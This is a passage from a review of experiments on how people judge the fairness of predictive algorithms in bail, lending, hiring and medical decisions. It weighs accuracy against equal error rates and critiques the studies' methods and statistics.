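The format of the information also affects people's ratings. Harrison and colleagues used bar charts that showed the relevant rates directly. In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues showed people pictures of ten individuals with a prediction for each, and found a preference for equal shares of favourable predictions instead. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the pictures made those shares much easier to work out than error rates, which require counting the mistakes in each group and then dividing. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), average agreement that the same discriminatory model was fair with respect to race ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, depending on how the experimenters presented it.

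The bail experiment told participants that a model wrongly denied bail to 45% of one group and 24% of the other, but not what share of each group would have missed their trial. This base rate is the most important omission, because without it, participants who object only to double standards had to guess whether the gap came from a double standard or just from a difference in risk.

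## Experiments that make people trade accuracy against equal errors

Choice experiments measure how much people value equality by what they would give up for it. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, for example, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) offered people three algorithms for predicting skin cancer. One was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, another for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. Choosing 90/92 over 89/99 lowers overall accuracy by three points and narrows the gap from ten points to two. Choosing 86/86 lowers overall accuracy by another five points and closes the gap, but it also gives women worse predictions than either alternative, so only someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to choose it. Participants put more weight on accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and more for prison sentences than for the amount of bail.

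How much accuracy a designer must give up to equalize errors depends on the method. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose algorithm approves 83% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in another, and judges 70% of all applicants correctly. Lowering the cut-off for everyone raises the 60% to 80% but cuts overall accuracy to 55%. Lowering it only for the disadvantaged group also raises the 60% to 80% and reduces accuracy by five points instead of fifteen, but it holds the two groups to different standards. Experimenters usually tell participants how much accuracy would be lost but not which method would be used.

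### How a conjoint experiment weighs each feature

A conjoint experiment estimates several such trades at once. Researchers describe two options by the same list of features, set the values at random, and ask people to choose one. They then repeat this with new values. Here is an invented pair of algorithms that decide who stays in jail before trial:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
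| Crime rate among released defendants | 20% | 25% |
| False positive rate, White defendants | 20% | 30% |
| False positive rate, minority defendants | 40% | 30% |

Someone who picks Algorithm 2 accepts more crime and more wrongly jailed White defendants in return for fewer wrongly jailed minority defendants and no gap between the groups. One choice cannot show which of these differences mattered. But over thousands of random pairs, algorithms with a 20% crime rate will, on average, resemble those with a 25% crime rate in every other respect, so if people choose the 20% ones more often, the crime rate must be the reason.

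The resulting estimate is the *average marginal component effect*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature changes and the others stay the same, averaged over all the values the others could take.

It also averages over people, so it is easy to misread. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an average effect near zero may hide strong but opposing preferences. The effect also does not show what most people prefer, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) explain in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*. Suppose six people in ten favour equal error rates only when everything else is nearly tied, while the other four reject the equal option every time. The estimated effect of equality would be negative even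 though most people mildly prefer it.

### The gap counts for less than the errors

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 American adults. About half considered pre-trial release and the rest bank loans. Each person saw ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, and chose one from each pair. The profiles listed a crime or default rate and separate false positive rates for White and minority people. A false positive meant that a low-risk person was kept in jail or denied a loan. The figures ranged from 10% to 50% for pre-trial release and from 0% to 10% for loans.

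The table shows by how many percentage points each feature lowered the chance that respondents would choose a decision-maker. The full-range columns show the published one-point effect multiplied by 40 for release and by 10 for loans.

| Feature | Release: one extra point | Loans: one extra point | Release: full range | Loans: full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 4.3 | 44 | 43 |
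| Minority false positive rate | 0.8 | 3.6 | 32 | 36 |
| White false positive rate | 0.6 | 2.6 | 24 | 26 |
| Gap between the two rates | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

On these figures, the two hypothetical algorithms above are almost tied. Algorithm 2 loses 5.5 points for its higher crime rate and 6 for its higher White false positive rate, but gains 8 for its lower minority rate and 4 for having no gap.

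The gap mattered little to respondents in the release scenario, where closing a gap of 20 percentage points was worth about as much as lowering both false positive rates by three. The weights also help with a comparison that Harrison and colleagues left out of their bail experiment, between unequal error rates and rates that are equally bad for everyone. Suppose a decision-maker wrongly jails 20% of low-risk White defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants. By these weights, raising the White rate to 40% would gain 4 points for closing the gap but lose 12 for the extra errors. Lowering the minority rate to 20% would gain 20 points, only 4 of them for closing the gap. On average, then, these respondents would rather keep the gap than close it by making more mistakes about White defendants.

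The effects of a single point are harder to interpret. Each point mattered about four times as much for loans as for release, but the range was four times as wide for release, so moving a figure across its whole range had nearly the same effect in both. Respondents probably judged each figure as high or low compared with the others they had seen, since it seems unlikely that Americans mind an unpaid loan four times as much as a crime. If so, the weights are good evidence of how the features rank, but not of how much extra crime the public would accept to narrow the gap by a given amount.

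Bansak and Paulson conclude that fairness was respondents' lowest priority. This holds for fairness as they measured it, which counts a gap between groups as equally unfair whether it favours or hurts minority people. But respondents put about a third more weight on wrongful denials of minority people than on those of White people, which is also a concern about racial justice that this measure does not capture. The difference in weight was especially large among non-White respondents and Democrats, smaller among White respondents, and absent among Republicans. Otherwise, the features ranked much the same across groups of respondents.

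Respondents' stated priorities differed from their choices. When asked directly after making their ten choices, 26% of those in the release scenario said equal false positive rates mattered most, 20% said low false positive rates, and 54% said a low crime rate. Yet the levels of the false positive rates had influenced their choices far more than the gap between groups. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may feel they ought to endorse it when asked.

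The layout may also have contributed. Respondents read a warning that unequal rates raise concerns about discrimination, but they had to calculate the gap themselves by subtracting one rate from the other in each of the twenty profiles. Bansak and Paulson checked whether the gap mattered more to people who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the layout explanation, but someone can spend a long time on a survey without doing any subtraction. Displaying the gap in its own row would be a better test.

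Wang and colleagues came a little closer to testing this trade-off in a hiring experiment with 1,919 American job seekers, where the description of each system stated whether it had an independent bias audit. An audit raised the chance that people would choose a system by about 7 points, while cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. But an audit only means that somebody will check for bias, so applicants could not tell from it whether the errors were equal across groups.

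### How quickly support for equal impact falls

Mourali and colleagues gave people a more direct choice between two algorithms. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as race and sex and was more accurate, but it made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. The "equal impact" algorithm removed that disparity but was less accurate. In their first experiment, 1,975 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, each made twelve choices about lending, insurance and health care. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the situation, including each algorithm's accuracy, which group was disadvantaged, and by how much.

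Participants chose equal impact in 53.5% of cases. Support for it was 65% when it reduced accuracy by 5 points, 56% when it reduced accuracy by 10 and 39% when it reduced accuracy by 20. Support rose from 47% to 61% as the disadvantage grew from 5% to 20%. The other features mattered much less. For example, support was 56% when the disadvantaged group was people of colour, 53% when it was women and 52% when it was people with disabilities.

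It is hard to tell from these figures how much accuracy people would give up for more equal errors, because the description of the disadvantage was vague. Participants read, for example, that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". This could mean a difference of 20 percentage points or a rate one fifth higher, and "misclassified" covers both qualified women who are refused a loan and unqualified women who get one. Mourali and colleagues noticed this problem and ran a second experiment with concrete numbers. Its 594 participants had to pass a comprehension check and then made five choices about loans. In the version with the largest disparity, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group.

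| Accuracy lost under equal impact | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not offered | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not offered | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | dropped |

The researchers left out the 20-point condition because a typing error gave one wrongful denial rate as 917%. Support also rose with the size of the gap in wrongful denials to be removed, from 29% at 4 points to 50% at 10 points and 73% at 20 points.

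Support fell below half when accuracy dropped by between 10 and 20 points in the first experiment, and by between 5 and 10 points in the second. Clearer numbers may have made people more cautious. But the design also drew attention to accuracy, because each participant saw the same disparity five times, with only the accuracy changing, and the instructions linked accuracy to the bank's profits.

It also matters who is harmed by the extra errors. If equal numbers of men and women are creditworthy, both algorithms in the second experiment wrongly refuse an average of 15% of creditworthy applicants, so the equal impact algorithm's extra mistakes must be loans to people who will not repay. Participants were therefore weighing equality partly against the bank's losses, and support still fell steeply. In the experiment by Bansak and Paulson, choosing a smaller gap could mean that more people were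 wrongly jailed or refused loans, so the two sets of results measure different trade-offs.

The two studies also disagree less about politics than they seem to. In the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, the estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for Independents and 33% for Republicans. It was 62% for women and 49% for men, and 66% for Black participants and 54% for White participants. The party and sex differences appeared again in the second experiment. But losing accuracy put Democrats and Republicans off to a similar degree. They differed mainly in their baseline support for equal impact, although a larger disadvantage affected Republicans' choices less. Similarly, Bansak and Paulson found that party made little difference to how people ranked the figures. The labels may also have widened the party gap in Mourali and colleagues' experiments,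 because "equal treatment" and "equal impact" sound like two sides of an American political argument, while Bansak and Paulson's profiles contained only numbers.

In the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues, Republicans on average leaned towards equal treatment at every level of disadvantage. The closest they came to supporting equal impact was indifference, when it reduced accuracy by only 5 points. Mourali and colleagues suggest that there is common ground because conservatives preferred equal impact when the inequality was large enough, but these averages do not show that preference.

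### What people are paying for

People seem to give up much less accuracy for equality when the inequality has no history behind it. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about bias in favour of people with brown hair. The options ranged from a system that strongly favoured them but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour them but was "highly incorrect". Between 68% (hiring) and 80% (prison sentences) chose one of the two more accurate options. Some explained that favouring one group is less harmful than mistreating another, and others that an inaccurate system is unfair to everyone. These results probably don't predict well how people would judge errors that hurt Black defendants.

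People appear more willing to give up efficiency for equality when an algorithm distributes help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports a poll of 144 Americans about free rides to court in a place where Black residents tended to live farther from the courthouse. Only 19% chose the policy that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular policy gave Black and White residents shares of the help that matched their shares of the population. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) reports a similar poll in which the vast majority would give up some efficiency to provide more rides to Black clients. These respondents were dividing up a benefit rather than accepting a less accurate prediction. They could also choose from a range of policies, which made it easy to give up a little efficiency for a partial gain in equality.

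### Why one experiment found a preference for equal shares

The adaptive experiment by Srivastava and colleagues seems to contradict Harrison and colleagues' finding that people prefer equal false positive rates. Srivastava and colleagues held overall accuracy equal and tested which kind of equality people cared about. One hundred Mechanical Turk workers judged algorithms that predicted reoffending, and another hundred judged algorithms that predicted skin cancer. In each test, participants saw the race and sex of ten people, marked by colour, along with what actually happened to each person and what two algorithms had predicted. They then said which algorithm was more discriminatory.

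The researchers wanted to match each participant to one of four ideas of fairness: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, or equal false discovery rates (the false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, and making it equal across groups is the same as predictive parity). They gave each idea a starting probability of 25% and updated the probabilities after every answer. Suppose someone who believes in demographic parity would call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory 70% of the time, and believers in each other idea would do so 40% of the time. If the participant picks Algorithm 1, the probability of demographic parity rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.4), or about 37%. A program then searched 9,262 possible tests for the one that would best separate the remaining ideas. In simulations, about 20 tests chosen this way were enough to identify a person's view, compared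 with at least 600 chosen at random.

Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, with each match having a probability above 80%. No other definition of fairness matched more than 4%. Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people in the crime scenario to favour equal false positive or false negative rates.

However, the main experiment did not include equal false positive rates as one of its four ideas. The researchers added them only in a follow-up with 50 people per scenario, where they also removed demographic parity. Equal false positive rates then matched the choices of 32% of participants in the crime scenario, more than any other idea, and 18% in the cancer scenario. (The chart captions describe equal false positive rates as capturing the majority's choices, which these figures contradict.) About half of the participants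 in each scenario matched none of the ideas, which suggests that demographic parity had captured a real preference. But the researchers never compared demographic parity and equal false positive rates directly. Harrison and colleagues did, and found a clear preference for equal false positive rates only when the inequalities hurt White defendants.

The pictures may also have favoured demographic parity by making error rates harder to compare, as Harrison and colleagues suspected. Srivastava and colleagues had already checked for this by showing the calculated figures to 20 people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 people in the crime scenario, which suggests that difficulty was not the whole reason there. In the cancer scenario it matched only 9, well below the original 73% and short of the majority the researchers report. With so few people, the cancer result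 is only weak evidence that ease of comparison mattered.

Some fairness rules seem harder to grasp than others, even when researchers explain them. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) taught each of 349 people one of four fairness rules for hiring and tested their understanding. People found equal false negative rates significantly harder to understand than the other rules. In hiring, a false negative is a qualified applicant who does not get an offer, so the hardest rule concerned wrongful denials. Equal false positive rates, which concern unqualified applicants who do get offers, did not cause the same difficulty. People may therefore find wrongful denials harder or easier to compare depending on which outcome researchers call positive.

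The question's wording probably contributed too. Harrison and colleagues asked people which model they would choose, whereas Srivastava and colleagues asked which was "more discriminatory". Someone who thinks of discrimination as treating groups differently might look only at the predictions, even when shown the true outcomes. One participant whom the program matched to demographic parity explained that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend. Another asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

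### Choosing an option without thinking it fair

All these experiments made participants choose between options. Someone choosing between a decision-maker that wrongly jails 45% of low-risk defendants and one that wrongly jails 50% will probably pick the first, and this counts as a preference even if they find both outrageous. The choice is useful to a court that must use one of the two, but it is no evidence that the public would consider either fair.

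Collecting ratings alongside choices helps only if participants are asked to rate fairness. Bansak and Paulson asked respondents to rate each decision-maker's performance from "very bad" to "very good", but a person can think that a system performs well and is unfair. Mourali and colleagues asked how acceptable each algorithm was. Average ratings for both algorithms were above the middle of the scale, so many participants who rejected an algorithm may still have found it acceptable.

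Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to choose between two AI hiring systems and, separately, to rate whether AI hiring was legitimate at all. The job seekers showed clear and consistent priorities in their choices, but they had no option to reject both systems. Their legitimacy ratings averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

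## Experiments that change the reason given for a gap

People who learn only that a model wrongly jails more defendants of one race than another have to guess why. The gap could come from a double standard, incomplete data or a real difference in risk, and a person might accept one of these explanations but not the others. In four recent studies, researchers gave participants part of an explanation, or a way of thinking about the gap, and tested whether this changed their judgements.

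### Expecting a gap

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people to judge a hospital's system for detecting cancer in patients from "Race A" and "Race B". Participants first learned how accurate a model was when trained on data from only one race. In the example printed in the paper, a model trained only on Race A is right 88% of the time and one trained only on Race B is right 78% of the time. Race A also has three times as much training data. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

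| Final system | Race A | Race B | Average, if the groups are equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gap kept | 88% | 78% | 83% |

Each race's own model gave 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, and keeping the gap leaves those figures unchanged. Setting both races at 88% raises Race B's figure by ten percentage points without lowering Race A's. Setting both at 83% lowers Race A's by five points and raises Race B's by five.

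The researchers combined seven sets of accuracy figures with four statements about training data, and every participant rated the systems in all 28 combinations. When the two separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both systems without a gap above the one with a gap. When participants saw no figures for separate models, they rated "both at the higher level" significantly above the other two systems. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating.

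Tong and colleagues present this as evidence for the infra-marginality argument, which holds that error rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. They write that participants judged parity unfair when the disparity reflected legitimate differences. But rating one system as less fair than another is not the same as rating it unfair, and one of the two comparisons behind the result is considerably stronger than the other.

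The gap-keeping system's lead over "both at the average" was statistically significant. Both systems have the same average accuracy, so participants were not giving up equality for better predictions overall. They may have objected to making the system worse for Race A. Similarly, Bansak and Paulson's respondents on average preferred keeping a gap to closing it by making more mistakes about White defendants. A rule such as "no race should do worse than it did with its own model" would explain this result. It would probably also explain why participants disliked a gap when the separate models were equally accurate, because the gap would then leave at least one race worse off than before. Someone could follow that rule without any view about what caused the gap.

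The comparison with "both at the higher level" is more interesting because that system satisfies the rule and also detects cancer equally well in both races. Anyone who rates the gap-keeping system as fairer is preferring worse cancer detection for Race B with no benefit to Race A. The evidence that people do this is weak, because the gap-keeping system's lead reached only p < 0.1 in three of the four sets of figures, short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

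The researchers also used the wrong kind of test. They ran independent t-tests, which assume that different people rated each system, when in fact the same people rated all of them. If n people rate two systems, and the ratings of each have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. An independent test sets ρ to zero. Suppose the averages of 85 people differ by 0.4 points and σ is 1.7. The independent test gives a t-value of 1.5, which is not significant. If generous raters mark everything up, so that ρ is 0.5, the correct value is 2.2, which is significant. If people who like one system dislike the other, so that ρ is −0.5, it is 1.3. The published results could therefore be too cautious or too bold. A paired test on the same data would settle which.

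Disbelief might also explain the odd preference. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning in the top three points of a seven-point scale. Such participants may well have wondered how a joint system could reach 88% for Race B when a model built for Race B reached 78%. When there were no separate figures to cast doubt on it, participants preferred "both at the higher level". Tong and colleagues prefer to explain the result by anchoring, meaning that participants judged every system by its distance from the original figures. Both explanations fit, and the researchers could have distinguished them by asking participants whether they thought each system was possible.

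The sample is another reason for caution. Tong and colleagues recruited through electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 194 finished, and the researchers excluded 109 of those. They removed people who rushed, answered repeated questions inconsistently or gave nearly the same score to everything. The last filter is a reasonable check on attention, but it would also remove someone who sincerely thought all the systems equally fair.

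The statements about training data come closest to testing whether the cause of a gap matters. In some questions, the race with the better model also had three or 20 times as much data, which suggests that the model for the other race was worse because it had too little data. Ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly in these questions. In others, the race with more data had the worse model, so a shortage of data could not explain the gap, and cancers were presumably harder to detect in that race. Participants then rated the gap-keeping system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that people excuse a gap more readily when the task is harder for one group than when the data are unbalanced.

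That is plausible, and the averages are consistent with it. But the inference again rests on comparing a significant result with a non-significant one instead of testing the difference between them, and the gap-keeping system had the highest average in both cases. The researchers also never asked participants what they thought had caused the gap.

Finally, the study varied accuracy rather than false positive rates. An accuracy of 78% could mean many missed cancers or many false alarms, and these are very different harms. Tong and colleagues considered showing how common cancer was in each group but decided that this would confuse people. Participants also saw no risk distributions or threshold, so they could not evaluate the infra-marginality argument itself. The study gives some evidence that people judge a gap less harshly when they have reason to expect it. It does not show whether knowing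 the base rates would make a defendant's false positive rate seem fairer.

### Tracing the gap to past discrimination

Critics of statistical approaches to fairness often argue that people would judge algorithms more harshly if they saw the historical context. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested this with 716 Americans in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*. All of them read about an investigation that found a company's hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants.

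The experiment varied two things, and each participant was in one of six groups. Half of the participants first read two paragraphs on racial discrimination in hiring, which explained that companies had long refused to hire Black applicants and that White applicants still have an advantage. Separately, a third of participants read that the algorithm learns from the company's past decisions, another third read this and also that the algorithm will reproduce any bias in those decisions, and the rest read no explanation of the algorithm.

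Neither the historical passage nor the explanations of how the algorithm learns changed the participants' average ratings. They rated the fairness of the algorithm's results at about −1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, and gave similar ratings for its procedure, its respect for applicants and how far they trusted it.

The average conceals a disagreement. Lima and colleagues had recruited roughly equal numbers of White participants, whom they called "advantaged", and other participants, whom they called "disadvantaged". The second group was mostly Black, Asian or mixed-race. Their regression estimates imply these average ratings:

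| Rating (−3 to 3) | White, no history | White, history | Others, no history | Others, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair results | −1.32 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Fair procedure | −1.11 | −1.47 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
| Respect for applicants | −1.34 | −1.57 | −1.35 | −1.04 |
| Trust | −1.27 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.29 |

After reading about past discrimination, White participants rated the algorithm lower and the other participants rated it higher. The difference between the two reactions was significant on all four measures. The researchers tested this difference directly, which avoids the mistake of inferring it from each group's significance level.

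The evidence for each group separately is less consistent. Among participants who were not White, the rise was significant for the three kinds of fairness but not for trust. Lima and colleagues say that White participants became more negative on every measure, but the coefficients they cite measure the difference between the two groups' reactions rather than the change among White participants. The published standard errors suggest that the fall among White participants was clear only for procedural fairness, where it was 0.35 points with a standard error of about 0.16. On the other measures it was between 0.23 and 0.28 points, which could be chance. All of these changes were small, and participants thought the algorithm was unfair to begin with.

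Lima and colleagues suggest that reading about a history of discrimination made some people more favourable to a discriminatory algorithm because it changed what they compared the algorithm with. The passage described human recruiters turning Black applicants away, and an algorithm that only gives them lower scores may look like an improvement. People with first-hand experience of such recruiters might feel this more strongly. If this explanation is right, a passage about the history of biased algorithms should have the opposite effect, and the researchers propose testing one.

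Lima and colleagues offer a different explanation for White participants, who may have needed a reminder of discrimination that others already had in mind. If so, the passage did not work by changing their beliefs, because it did not increase anyone's stated belief that hiring is racially unjust. White participants who read the passage also described themselves as more liberal than those who did not, probably because random assignment produced unbalanced groups. The researchers found no sign that political orientation explained the racial differences in ratings, but the imbalance makes such small shifts harder to interpret.

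In an experiment with 604 people, Kim, Lee and Oh (*Questioning Artificial Intelligence*) found that racial identity affects how people respond to racially biased automated decisions. Reporting only the average reaction could easily hide such effects, particularly if most participants are White.

Participants who read the explanations of how the algorithm learns agreed more strongly that algorithms reproduce human biases, but on average they didn't rate this algorithm as any less fair. White participants who read the fuller explanation did become more negative about the algorithm's results than the others did. *Explaining Models* (2019), an older experiment with more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers, found that explanations did affect fairness judgements, and that some styles of explanation made a model seem less fair than other styles did. Those explanations helped people to judge a particular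 model, whereas Lima and colleagues described how such algorithms learn in general. A general account adds little when readers already know that the algorithm marks down equally qualified Black applicants.

That last point also limits what the experiment can show about uneven errors. The scenario rules out an innocent explanation from the start, because applicants with similar qualifications get different scores. The historical passage can explain where the wrong came from, but it can't change the fact that the gap is a wrong. By contrast, someone who reads only that a model's false positive rates differ across groups doesn't know whether anyone was treated differently.

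### Making up for the past

One response to a gap caused by past discrimination is to favour the group that was discriminated against. Lima and colleagues studied this in their hiring and bail experiments on deliberate favouritism, which had 1,193 participants in total. The "affirmative" algorithm favoured people from historically marginalised groups over similar people from other groups, the "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, the "fair" one treated similar people alike, and the control description did not say how the algorithm treated different groups. The descriptions used none of these labels and named no groups, so participants had to decide who counted as marginalised.

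The researchers also varied what participants did first. Some read that hiring or bail decisions had long disadvantaged certain groups and then rated how fair such decisions are. Others gave that rating without reading anything, and the rest did neither. In the bail experiment, the passage made people think worse of bail decisions on every measure. In the hiring experiment, it lowered only their view of whether the procedure is fair. The passage did not change how people in either experiment rated the algorithms, including the one that favoured the groups it had described as victims.

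This result probably doesn't contradict the same team's other experiment, where history did matter once the researchers separated participants by race. Each experiment had 12 conditions with about 50 people in each, of whom perhaps 17 were not White. With so few people, opposite reactions as small as those in the table above would have been almost impossible to detect.

#### The political divide

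Political views made a clearer difference, at least in hiring. Participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. According to the published estimates, the most conservative participants rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about equally fair, while the most liberal rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6.

Most of this difference comes from the discriminatory algorithm, which liberals rated much lower than conservatives did. Liberals also trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more than conservatives did, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how *fair* they thought it was. In the bail experiment, the political differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant, and people's views differed by race instead.

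Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals rated affirmative hiring algorithms as positively as fair ones, but their own estimates do not support this. Across the hiring experiment, the fair algorithm scored 1.2 points higher than the affirmative one for fairness, and that lead hardly changed with politics, so even the most liberal participants would have put it more than a point ahead. Among those participants, it also led by roughly half a point for trust and 0.7 points for support. The researchers seem to have concluded that the two algorithms' ratings were similar because they changed with politics at a similar rate.

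The same problem affects their conclusion about race. They report that participants from racial minorities rated affirmative bail algorithms as highly as fair ones. But if about a third of the participants in each condition were not White, as in the whole sample, the published figures imply that these participants rated the fair algorithm about 1.4 points higher for fairness than the affirmative one. Among White participants the difference was about 2.3 points. Minority participants did rate the affirmative algorithm about a point higher than the discriminatory one, while White participants rated the two similarly.

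Liberals and conservatives both thought it fairest to treat similar people alike. They disagreed about whether it matters which group an algorithm favours when it fails to do so, which is a narrower disagreement than the paper's summary suggests.

Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to beliefs about who is marginalised. When they asked participants to name marginalised groups, 82% mentioned racial minorities and 23% mentioned women or men. Liberals were more likely to name most of the common groups, and White participants in the bail experiment were less likely than others to name racial minorities. So people who saw more marginalisation tended to rate affirmative algorithms more favourably. This is suggestive, but participants named the groups after giving their ratings and may have chosen ones that fitted those ratings.

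The wording may also have made the affirmative algorithm hard to like. Participants read that it "was found to be prioritizing" marginalised groups, which sounds like a fault someone discovered. They were not told that its makers intended to correct an injustice, or how much correction was needed. A description that stated this purpose would better test whether people accept redress as a reason for treating groups differently.

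Political views were also associated with judgements about algorithms in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), in which 329 people judged which facts about a defendant a bail algorithm could fairly use. Party made a difference in the experiments by Mourali and colleagues too. Both findings concern beliefs people already hold. In the favouritism experiments, reading two paragraphs of history did little to change such beliefs.

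### Asking who benefits and who deserves to

People may also judge a gap differently if they first consider what the decision does for those affected. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested this with 109 science and engineering students at a laboratory in Zurich. The students imagined an American employment agency that uses predictions to decide which unemployed people get job coaching. Nobody would find work without coaching, and some people would not find it even with coaching. The agency coaches those it predicts will find work if coached.

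Participants saw tables of correct and incorrect predictions for Black and White job seekers and then chose one of four measures for comparing the two groups. The first was accuracy, and the second was the share of people who get a place (demographic parity). The third was the share of people who get a place among those who would find work with one (equality of opportunity, or equal rates of wrongful denial). The fourth was the share of *all* job seekers who get a place and then find work, which the researchers call the "true positives comparison".

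Half of the participants picked directly from this list. The other half reached a choice by answering two questions. They first decided who benefits: everyone who gets a place, only those who get a place and find work, or everyone whom the model classifies correctly. They then decided who deserves to benefit, which determined whether they compared benefits across all Black and White job seekers or only across those who would find work with coaching, on the grounds that places for other people waste money.

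| Comparison | White and Black figures | Chosen directly (54 people) | Chosen through the questions (55 people) | Expected if those 55 answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% and 72% | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 88% and 67% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equality of opportunity | 78% and 69% | 17 | 31 | 27 or 28 |
| True positives comparison | 69% and 46% | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The questions raised the share of participants choosing equality of opportunity from under a third to over half, and lowered the share choosing accuracy from a third to about a tenth. But the last column suggests that this shift came from how the answers were matched to the options. There were three possible answers about benefit and two about desert, which makes six combinations. Everyone who said that only successful job seekers should count ended up with equality of opportunity, whatever they had said about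 benefit, so three of the six combinations led there. Someone answering at random would have ended up with it half the time.

Kandul and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the choices did not differ significantly from random ones. They note that this could mean indifference, or strong convictions that happen to be evenly spread. But the result gives little support to their conclusion that the questions helped people make better-informed choices. A fairer test would be to ask people to think about benefit and desert, and then let them choose from the original list.

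The paper emphasises the rise in the true positives comparison, which follows from the view that coaching benefits only people who find work. It reports a z-score of 3.28 for this change, which would be highly significant. But a rise from 4 of 54 people to 10 of 55 gives a z-score of about 1.7, which is not significant at the usual level. The rise in equality of opportunity is better supported, with a z-score of about 2.6, although the layout of the routes may have caused it.

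Some of the percentages must also be wrong. If 88% of White job seekers got a place, and 69% got a place and found work, then 19% got a place and did not find work. But if that 69% is 78% of all those who could have found work, only about 12% could not have, which is less than the 19% who got a place and did not find work. The 78% matches the share of *places* that led to a job (69 divided by 88), so the researchers may have reported positive predictive value by mistake, or they may have mislabelled the 88%. Either way, the correct gap for equality of opportunity is eight or nine points, so the ranking of the four gaps by size stands. Participants worked from the tables and had to calculate their chosen figures correctly before continuing.

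Of the 55 participants who answered the question about desert, 31 thought that only people who would find work should count as deserving, and 24 thought that all job seekers should. This matters for error rates because a false positive rate or a false negative rate covers only people with one of the two actual outcomes. To compare false positive rates among defendants, one has to think that those who would not have reoffended have a special claim to freedom, and most people probably do. It is less obvious that unemployed people have a weaker claim to help if they would not find work afterwards.

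Thinking about benefit and desert did not make the allocation itself seem significantly more or less fair. Participants rated its fairness at the start and again after calculating the figures for their chosen comparison, and the two halves of the sample did not differ significantly either time. The second ratings did vary with the comparison people had chosen, although everyone was rating the same allocation. Those who had compared accuracy, where the gap was five points, gave it 4.2 out of 7, while those who had compared true positives, where the gap was 23 points, gave it 2.5.

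Kandul and colleagues conclude that people respond to the size of the gap rather than to the measure. They estimate that an extra ten points of gap lowered the fairness rating by about 0.6. This is what one would expect, but their data cannot clearly separate the effect of the gap's size from that of the measure, because each measure came with only one gap. People also chose their own measure, so those who already thought the allocation fair may have been more likely to choose accuracy. Assigning the measures at random would prevent this self-selection.

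### Supplied reasons and existing beliefs

In the three experiments that gave different people different information, the information did not change average ratings of fairness. Tong and colleagues found that ratings did depend on the information, but they showed every participant all 28 versions. Their participants could see which figures changed from one question to the next, and may have concluded that the changes ought to matter. A person who gets one explanation of one system can't make that comparison. This difference in design could explain much of the difference in results. Real defendants and job applicants are more like the person who gets one explanation.

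People's prior beliefs seem to matter more. In the experiment on past injustice, participants who believed more strongly that hiring is racially unjust rated the algorithm as less fair. Reading about injustice did not strengthen that belief, because most participants already agreed that discrimination persists. These correlations do not prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. Still, an agency that hopes to make a gap acceptable by explaining it should expect many people to already have their own explanation.

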